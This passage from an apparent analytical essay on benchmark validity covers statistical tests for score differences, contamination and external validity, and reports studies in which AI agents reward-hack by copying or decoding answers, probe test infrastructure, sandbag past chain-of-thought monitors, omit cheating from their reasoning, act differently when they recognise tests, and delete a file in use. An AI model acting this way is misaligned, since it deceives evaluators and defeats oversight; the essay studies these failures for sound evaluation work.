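Researchers who think of contamination as a confounder will try to make it equal across conditions, but that remedy may not suit their claim. Equal contamination is enough to show that the tools caused a gain on these 300 tasks, but it doesn't support the claim that the system can repair 22% of bugs, and Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may have inflated their absolute scores. Nor does it help a company with a 60% threshold, which has only one model. The company needs items the model hasn't seen, whatever the problem is called.

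Fresh items are the wrong remedy if the model has learned the pattern rather than the particular item, because new items written to the same pattern will have the same problem. Knowing how the answer reached the model is therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than knowing which kind of validity is threatened.

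## Is the difference between two scores larger than chance?

Even if neither model has seen the tasks, both ran in the same harness, and everyone agrees that the tasks measure bug fixing, A's lead of 20 tasks could still be luck. Conclusion validity is therefore a separate question. A significance test doesn't rule out the other threats either, since a model that had memorised the answers could easily pass one. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and software engineers also rarely discuss conclusion validity.

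Chance can affect the difference between two scores in several ways. The benchmark's developers could have collected other tasks or used other repositories, and either model might have done better or worse on a second run. The claim being made determines which of these matter.

### Three calculations from the same scores

Much current advice comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a "super-population", an unseen and unlimited supply of similar questions. The score is then an estimate, and its standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from which questions were drawn.

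For a score p on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.2 points for each model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points. Dividing the 4-point lead by 3.1 gives a z of 1.3, which is below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. Two equally good models would reach that threshold only about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −2 to +10 points. Because that range includes both no lead and a 10-point lead, the two totals alone don't establish that A would win on new tasks or that the models are equally good.

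However, both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison is possible. Suppose A alone solved 60 tasks, B alone solved 40, and the models had the same result on the other 400. With b = 60 and c = 40, the standard error of the difference is

√((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / √n = √(0.2 − 0.0016) / √500 ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 points, which gives a z of 2.0 and an interval from 0.1 to 7.9 points. Pairing helps because a hard task tends to be hard for both models, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. If the tasks are independent, this is some evidence that A would also do better on new ones. It is borderline evidence, though. The exact McNemar test, which asks how often 100 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, gives a probability of 5.7% and just misses the threshold.

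Tasks from the same repository probably aren't independent, though. The design effect estimates how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per repository, about 42, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the paired differences within a repository. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is about 3.0. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, which raises it to 3.5 points, and z falls to about 1.15. The 500 tasks are then equivalent to about 165 independent ones, and the score difference is weak evidence that A would beat B on code from other repositories.

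A correlation of 0.05 may be somewhat high. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analysed the results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, which also has 500 tasks from 12 repositories. Differences between repositories accounted for a median of 3.4% of the variation in a system's results, and 1.2% after Qiu allowed for task difficulty. These figures are for single systems and may not hold for paired differences. Even with ρ at 0.012, z would be only about 1.6. Clustering can matter much more on other benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after correcting for clustering and 0.44 without the correction.

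The correction is needed only if the claim extends beyond the 12 repositories. If A's developer claims only that A would fix more of the next bugs in those same repositories, the choice of repositories adds no sampling error, and the standard error of 2.0 points is about right. So z = 2.0 can be correct for this narrower claim and z = 1.15 for the broader one.

### How small is too small?

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many newer benchmarks are too small for this approximation to be reliable. They simulated 80,000 sets of benchmark results with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller benchmarks contained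 it less often. If a model answers all 20 questions on a benchmark correctly, its interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that its ability is known exactly. The clustered and paired versions of the formulas also failed on small samples.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or, for a single score on independent questions, the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more reliable for small samples. They don't dispute that the central limit theorem works for large samples, but they don't specify a minimum sample size. The choice hardly matters for A's score, since the usual interval runs from 57.7% to 66.3% and the Wilson interval from 57.7% to 66.1%.

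The objection is stronger for the clustered calculation, where the relevant sample is 12 repositories. Qiu tested a common method that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole repositories. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time when 40 tasks came from eight repositories, but 53% of the time when they came from two. A standard error based on 12 repositories is therefore uncertain and may be too small. To address this, Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark.

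### Running the same model twice

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. A developer who ran a model once could therefore report a gain of two or three points that came entirely from chance.

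Small differences early in a run can grow. On one task, two runs of the same model produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory solved the task. Both runs used temperature 0, which in theory removes randomness, but in practice the details of how hardware and software carry out the calculations still vary. Lowering the temperature also changes the system under test, and one model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when this was done. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

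Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1.2 points for both A and B. If results vary independently from task to task, two runs of A alone would disagree on about 72 tasks. A and B disagreed on 100, so much of the apparent difference between them may be variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, variation between a model's answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs can therefore reduce the noise considerably. In one comparison of two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five successive versions of each model raised z from 1.7 to 3.5.

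Evaluators have to average repeated runs within each task before testing the difference between two models. If someone ran both models ten times and treated the results as 5,000 independent tasks, a 60–40 split in every run would give a z of 6.3 with no new tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that even identical reruns could make a result look arbitrarily significant.

### One lead among many

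A test at the 5% level allows for only one comparison. If someone picked A and B as the top two of ten models after seeing the scores, a large gap could have appeared by chance in any of 45 pairs. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 45. With 100 disagreements, A would then need a lead of about 33 tasks. According to Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, whether the correction is needed depends on the claim. It is needed to declare A the best of the ten, but not to compare A and B if they were named in advance.

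Several groups have tested how many published leads are statistically significant. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the exact McNemar test to the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. None of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries differed significantly, but adjacent entries have the smallest gaps by construction, and the median gap was a single task. The result for all 435 possible pairs is more informative. Of these, 194 differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and 41 did afterwards. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider spread of scores, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs differed significantly.

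Many leads on other leaderboards are doubtful too. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, asked whether benchmarks had enough questions to detect the observed gaps 80% of the time. They had too few for 11 of 40 pairs of models on one leaderboard, and for 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten of another. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the second figure to 6 of 9. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such tests, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in a public comparison were not significant after correction.

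These figures don't show that the models in question are equally good. Liu and colleagues stress this, and they had only one run per entry. Their figures concern leaderboard positions, so they don't measure what share of the improvements announced in papers is real.

### What are the tasks a sample of?

Statisticians disagree more about whether the formulas apply than about the formulas themselves. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of a report by the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

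If the 500 tasks are all anyone cares about, they are not a sample, and the only chance variation is between runs. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) notes that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on using language models to select papers for literature reviews, calls sampling error "meaningless" when researchers have results for every paper in the review. Wang thinks this rarely describes an AI benchmark and gives exceptions such as a driving test with published questions. A company choosing between A and B also cares about bugs that aren't among the 500.

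Even when benchmark tasks are meant to represent a wider domain, nobody drew them from it at random. Bean and colleagues found that designers often use whatever data are readily available. A standard error doesn't include the error that comes from choosing convenient repositories. Huang gives an idea of how large that error could be. When Huang weighted SWE-bench Verified's 12 repositories equally instead of by number of tasks, one system's score moved by 12 points. Neither weighting is obviously right for a company with its own code.

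The standard error is still useful as an optimistic estimate of the uncertainty, because it assumes ideal sampling. If A's lead could easily be luck even under that assumption, there is little reason to expect it on other code. Even when luck is an unlikely explanation, A's developer still has to argue that the 12 repositories resemble the code in question, which is a matter of external validity.

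### What would settle a disputed lead

More runs would settle only some versions of the dispute. The table shows the standard error for each claim, assuming the lead stays at four points, scores vary between runs by 1.2 points, and ρ is 0.05. The middle row uses the plain paired formula, which slightly overstates the error when the repositories are fixed.

| Claim: A does better on… | One run each | Ten runs each |
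|---|---|---|
| these 500 tasks | 1.7 points (z = 2.4) | 0.5 points (z = 7.5) |
| new tasks from the same 12 repositories | 2.0 points (z = 2.0) | 1.2 points (z = 3.4) |
| tasks from other repositories | 3.5 points (z = 1.15) | 3.1 points (z = 1.3) |

For the last claim, the team needs more repositories. On the same assumptions, taking five tasks from each of about 107 repositories and running each model ten times would give it an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point lead. That is 535 tasks, only slightly more than it has now. Qiu found a similar benefit from variety in a mathematics benchmark built from question templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates and 2.7 points when each problem had its own template.

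The team should also decide beforehand which models it will compare and how large a lead would matter. If the company would switch only for a gain of at least two points, an interval from 0.1 to 7.9 doesn't settle whether to switch, even though it excludes zero. An interval entirely above two points would justify switching. One entirely between −2 and +2 would show that the difference is too small to matter, which a non-significant result alone can't show.

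## What happens when the tested system can affect its own score?

The calculations about A's lead count every pass as a bug that A fixed. Suppose someone reads A's logs and finds that in 45 of its 310 passes, A came across the programmers' original repair and copied it. A's score would then be too high, and more tasks or more runs would only give a more precise estimate of that inflated score.

Experimenters have long had to deal with subjects who react to a study. The standard lists of threats include hypothesis guessing. A related worry is the Hawthorne effect, where people may work differently because they know someone is observing them. But a programmer in an experiment usually can't open the answer key or edit the scoring software.

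An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can sometimes affect its own score. To fix bugs, it has to read files and run programs, and it may find the answers or the grading software with the same tools. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If shortcuts earned high scores in training, the model may look for them in a test too. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online.

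### From an open shortcut to a misleading score

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a condition they call protocol validity. Under this condition, a score supports a capability claim only if the agent needs that capability to earn the score. A benchmark with good tasks and a sensible metric can still fail it, because the protocol includes the files, tools, feedback and scoring code the agent works with.

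A score can mislead when the test protocol exposes an answer or some control over the score, the agent uses it, and people credit the result to the intended capability. An auditor has to check each of these steps, because an agent may read a hidden file without using it, in which case the exposure doesn't invalidate the score. A score can also mislead without any strategy by the agent, as in one benchmark that gave full marks for an empty submission.

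The size of the distortion is the gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same tasks without it. In the example, the team closes the shortcut and reruns the 45 tasks. A solves 20 of them again and fails 25, so its total falls to 285, or 57%. G is therefore five points, and B leads with 58%, provided that an audit of B's passes finds no shortcuts. A one-point lead could easily be chance, so the team has learned that A's advantage is gone rather than that B is better.

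Evaluators who can't rerun the tasks have to decide how to count the suspect passes, and their choice can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The table compares METR's three estimates with A's score under the same rules.

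| Treatment of the shortcut passes | A's score | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 62% (310 of 500) | over 270 hours |
| Count as failures | 53% (265 of 500) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 58% (265 of 455) | about 71 hours |
| Close the shortcut and rerun | 57% (285 of 500) | no estimate |

METR considers none of its figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the suspect attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the 95% interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the suspect attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly, which is false for 20 of A's 45.

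The same caution applies to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. The 15.4-point difference is probably larger than G, since some models might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

### How far to trust a language model as auditor

To avoid reading thousands of long logs by hand, Shao and colleagues gave most of the work to a language model. The model judges selected evidence from the log, the submission and the scoring record, and must cite the exact place that supports each link of the chain. Further checks compare those citations with the original records.

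An audit of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks found evidence of misleading scores in 67.0% of the runs on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and 66.7% of those on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks. No other group of runs exceeded 21.7%, and five groups had no cases. These percentages don't show how common the problem is across benchmarks, because the auditors had picked out suspicious runs beforehand for five of the groups, and the Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed. In most of the Frontier Science cases, the agent found the source paper and copied its solution.

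G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the five cases with a suitable comparison. Shortcuts can therefore account for most of a score, but five cases, one of them a probe the researchers built, are weak evidence of the typical gap.

The judge also makes mistakes. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied (a recall of 0.76) and wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine solutions. Its precision was 0.94 (29 of 31 flags), but precision depends on how common copying is. With the same error rates on a benchmark where 5% of runs cheat, only about one flag in five would be right. The judge probably makes fewer false flags elsewhere, since it flagged none of the 820 runs in the five clean groups. A limitation that is harder to fix is that the search for evidence must be directed to the right places, so a new kind of shortcut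 may never reach the judge.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the benchmark's own grader reproduces the score, whether the agent computed its answer, whether it reported the outcome truthfully, and whether five repeated runs agree. A language model only labels the evidence, by majority vote, and fixed rules make the decisions. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, cleared all four checks. A pass also fails if the result is unstable or the grader can't run again offline, so the other 65 weren't all cases of cheating.

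### Cheating rates depend on the opportunity

Comparing models' use of shortcuts requires giving them all the same opportunity. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberate shortcut in each of three data-analysis tasks. In two of them, an agent can look up answers through related records in the training data instead of learning the general pattern. The third contains only noise, so any real gain in accuracy has to come from fitting the public test answers. The benchmark also scores each solution on a hidden test set where the shortcut doesn't work.

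Across seven agents, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and an agent that barely attempts a task has little chance to cheat on it. In the other 79 runs, its rate was 46.8%.

Agents told to maximise a score may cheat because they are following that instruction, so Prasad and colleagues added a rule against such shortcuts to half of the runs. The cheating rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more with the rule than without it. Warnings worked better in Kouremetis's study, where the strictest one reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the agents that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the test's infrastructure.

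In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for unearned passes, in which an agent gets full credit without showing the intended ability. They counted an unearned pass as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent deliberately exploited something that affected its grade. For example, one agent put working tests in the wrong file and passed because the grader didn't detect the mistake. They counted this pass as unearned but not as a violation.

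Their 3,810 passing runs come from five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, they compared models from the same developer on tasks that all the compared models had passed. The share of these tasks with a violation in at least one passing attempt rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

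The newest models also passed fewer tasks, but that explains little of the fall in violations. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 67%. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the models didn't all have the same access to the network or to old versions of the code, where many of the answers were. Their judges' accuracy is also uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31. The judges matched all 31, but the eight disputed runs were presumably harder to judge.

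In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs, far below the 68% that Luo and colleagues report on SWE-bench Pro. The two figures don't conflict, because AISI counted attempts in all runs on cybersecurity tasks, while Luo and colleagues counted passed software tasks with at least one violation.

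The security company Gray Swan launched the most current comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios: 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8% and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, but some of the behaviour has nothing to do with inflating a score. In one case, an agent supposed to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. A buyer would want to know about that, but couldn't use the rate to correct a benchmark score.

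### When a model recognises the test

A model can also affect its score without touching the answers or the grader, by recognising a test and behaving differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias the score in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Many models can tell tests from ordinary use to some degree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.7 for every model. But a classifier might succeed only because test prompts have a distinctive format, and a model that detects a test may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open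 models and found that a model's ability to detect tests can be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently in them.

The evidence on behaviour is reassuring for most models but not all. A compliance gap is the difference between how readily a model complies when it thinks its answers are being observed and when it thinks they aren't. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), earlier researchers found a gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. Others found that models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what they do. The kind of awareness may matter more than the amount. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that awareness predicts compliance when the model thinks the test measures its capabilities, and warns against treating all mentions of a test alike.

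Models can also guess wrong about what an evaluation measures. Forkast describes a test by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the evaluation in some samples and was completely mistaken about what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of them. Hypothesis guessing in people has the same complication, since a participant who guesses wrong can distort the result in an unexpected direction.

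Developers already discount their own results when a model shows awareness of being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of safety tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment at all because the model mentioned being tested so often. A lack of such remarks doesn't prove that a model is unaware of the test, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of tests and grading without always stating it.

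### Why safety claims suffer most

Shortcuts make high scores doubtful, but an auditor can look for them in the log of each pass. Safety claims often rest on low scores, which people take to mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability. But a model can also score low by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model sandbags a hacking task, its log may look just like that of a model that can't do the task.

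A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much it could matter. An evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would score low by accident 5% of the time, and a model without it would score low 95% of the time. After a low score, the probability that the model has the ability is

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%

If a model with the ability would hide it 30% of the time, its chance of a low score rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%. The probability that a model with a low score has the ability then becomes 8.1%, about six times as high as before. More test items could reduce the 5% chance of an accidental low score, but not the 30% chance that the model hides its ability.

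Nobody knows the real value of that 30%, and it may be close to zero. Developers have shown that a model can hide an ability if they ask it to. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could sandbag without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. Those monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Transformer, a news site, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

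Good conduct in a test raises the same doubt. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect such limits, or it may have recognised the test. Apollo found more awareness of tests in Astra than before and, as Transformer reports, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI says in the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

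METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to evade detection. By this reasoning, the drops in Astra models' cheating rates to 0% and 0.8% are ambiguous. They are still better evidence than a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating, because copying an answer usually leaves a trace in the log of the agent's actions even if the agent never mentions it.

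### Old threats or a broken assumption?

One could argue that this problem isn't new, because school exams have it too. Students want high marks, practise for the test and sometimes cheat, and schools respond with supervision and fresh questions. Shao and colleagues' remedies are similar: keeping grading files out of the agent's reach, resetting the environment between runs, and checking that submissions are valid. The taxonomy also covers these faults. An answer key the agent can read is a defect of instrumentation, and Messick would call the points gained from it construct-irrelevant variance. People may also underperform deliberately, as when someone seeking compensation for an injury exaggerates it in a medical test.

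The exam comparison supports the measurement view more than the experimental one. Exam designers expect test-takers to want a high score, whereas the usual lists of threats to experiments mostly describe participants who get tired, drop out or try to please the researcher. Those threats also tend not to return once a researcher has dealt with them, whereas shortcuts may. Luo and colleagues repaired one task so that the recorded exploit no longer worked, but a copy of the protected material remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. They therefore recommend running fresh agents after every repair, as well as replaying the old exploit.

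Checking for cheating is also harder when the evidence comes from the model being tested. In AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their chain of thought. If developers penalise the misbehaviour their monitors detect, they may train models to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it. This is one reason METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought.

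The old categories still describe what goes wrong when a model uses shortcuts, but we can no longer assume that an audit of one model holds for the next. Sandbagging is a more serious problem, because the usual remedy for subjects who react to being studied is to hide the study's purpose, and that fails if the model can recognise a test.

Researchers could investigate how serious the break is. For shortcuts, they could repair a benchmark, fix its harness and access rules, and run several generations of models on it. If unearned passes stayed rare, shortcuts would be ordinary faults that a careful designer can remove. If later models kept finding routes that earlier ones had missed, the threat would be adapting. Luo and colleagues' data give some support to the second possibility, since only Fable 5 committed violations on 25 tasks and only Opus 4.7 did on one, but unequal access could explain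 some of that difference.

To test whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, researchers would have to vary only whether the model believes it is in a test, for example by altering its internal representation of being tested. Testing whether auditors can detect sandbagging calls for a blind trial. One team could train some models to hide an ability and leave others without it, and auditors who don't know which is which would try to tell them apart. Success wouldn't prove that the auditors could catch a model that sandbags without being trained to. But if they did little better than guessing, a low score alone would be weak grounds for calling a model safe.

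## Do scores carry over to real work and to safety in use?

Suppose an audit clears A completely. It copied no answers, it acts the same whether or not it recognises a test, and its lead is too large to be luck. The software company still doesn't know whether A would fix more of the company's own bugs than B, or whether A would be safe to use there. These are questions of external validity, a term that covers at least three kinds of transfer:

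- Other items of the same kind: would A still lead on new bug reports from the same 12 repositories?
- Other settings: would A lead on the company's code, with the company's programmers giving the instructions and reviewing the repairs?
- Later systems: would a result for today's A hold for the next version?

*Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* uses "external validity" to mean transfer between datasets that represent the same task, which is mostly transfer to new test items. How far scores fell on the remake of ImageNet depended partly on how the researchers picked the new images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that on one version of the remake, the 13 best models lost at most one percentage point of top-five accuracy, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

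A new setting can lower scores much more. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) studies models that an AI hiring platform trained separately for three firms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on their own firm's applications, and between 0.47 and 0.51 on another firm's.

### Control against realism

Testing in realistic settings is the obvious remedy, but it usually gives researchers less control. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers on a complex task chosen for the study. They estimated that AI features cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error, and they warn that the effect may not carry over from the lab to other work, other tools or later years.

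Benchmark designers face the same choice. Fixed tasks with automatic tests are easy to repeat, but designers must leave out whatever the tests can't score. If they add real clients and vague requests, they need human graders, can include fewer tasks, and may no longer test two models under the same conditions. Software engineering reviewers disagree about this choice, and no general rule settles it.

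METR tried to keep both control and realism in a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks in open-source projects on which they had worked for five years on average. They described each task and forecast how long it would take, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools on it. They completed 246 tasks. The quantity of interest was

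S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

so a negative S means that AI saves time. The developers forecast −24%. Experts in machine learning forecast −38% and economists −39%. The result was +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%, so the tools slowed the developers down. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

This is a true experiment, and all four kinds of validity apply without adjustment:

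- Internal validity is strong, because the coin toss came after the developers had defined the tasks. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts. The raw difference was 34%, and correcting for difficulty brought it down to 19%.
- Conclusion validity is adequate for the direction of the effect and poor for its size.
- Construct validity depends on the wording. The treatment was permission to use AI, and the developers used none in 16.4% of the recorded tasks where they could have. They also reported their own times.
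- External validity is limited. The projects averaged over 1.1 million lines of code, and AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say the result is compatible with large gains on small new projects.

They also treat the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in real use than benchmark scores suggest. But both results can be correct, because a benchmark measures what a model does alone and the trial measured what a person gains from having it. In some of the trial's projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests. Such code might pass a benchmark's tests but still leave the developer with work to do or give a maintainer reasons to reject it.

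### When the trial stopped working

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (−15% to +9%), and both intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

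METR discusses most of these problems as selection effects, but the taxonomy separates those that need different remedies. Tasks that developers never submitted limit external validity, because the trial misses the work on which AI helps most, but they don't bias the comparison among submitted tasks. Tasks that developers abandoned after random assignment threaten internal validity, since the tasks left in the two conditions may no longer be comparable. Unclear working times are a measurement problem, which better recruitment wouldn't solve. METR is considering a return to fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit but would lose some of the realism that made the first trial valuable.

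The two trials also illustrate that a result may not transfer to later systems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up. The 19% slowdown remains a sound result about early-2025 tools, but it doesn't generalize to all AI coding tools.

### More code, and how much more software

Field studies can follow newer tools over longer periods, but without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences, comparing those who had started with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

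Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Some of that rise was a general trend, and the main estimate of AI's contribution is a factor of 1.46. The pull requests also got larger, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The average gain from adopting AI was 44% in newer repositories. In older ones it was 12% and not statistically significant, which fits METR's first trial.

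Meanwhile, the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and all long-term maintenance costs. Their section on threats is much better than the usual list. In it, they state the assumption that the causal claim needs, give the range of estimates under other methods, and explain why a company with unlimited AI budgets probably shows an upper bound on the effect.

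Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output from code changes through to product use, with data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers recorded 180% more sets of code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Most of the four app marketplaces studied had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased.

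Demirer and colleagues think that human work, such as reviewing code, holds back the later stages. Their data don't cover software that companies build for internal use, and they can judge quality only indirectly. Still, a 30% rise in releases is a substantial gain, but a sixth of what you would expect from counting code changes.

The same loss could affect a choice between A and B. Suppose both models attempt 500 of the company's bugs and succeed as often as on the benchmark, but the programmers have time to check only half of each model's attempts. They would end up with about 155 good repairs from A and 145 from B, so A's lead would shrink from 20 repairs to 10. If A's failures also took longer to spot than B's, the lead could disappear.

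### A more realistic benchmark

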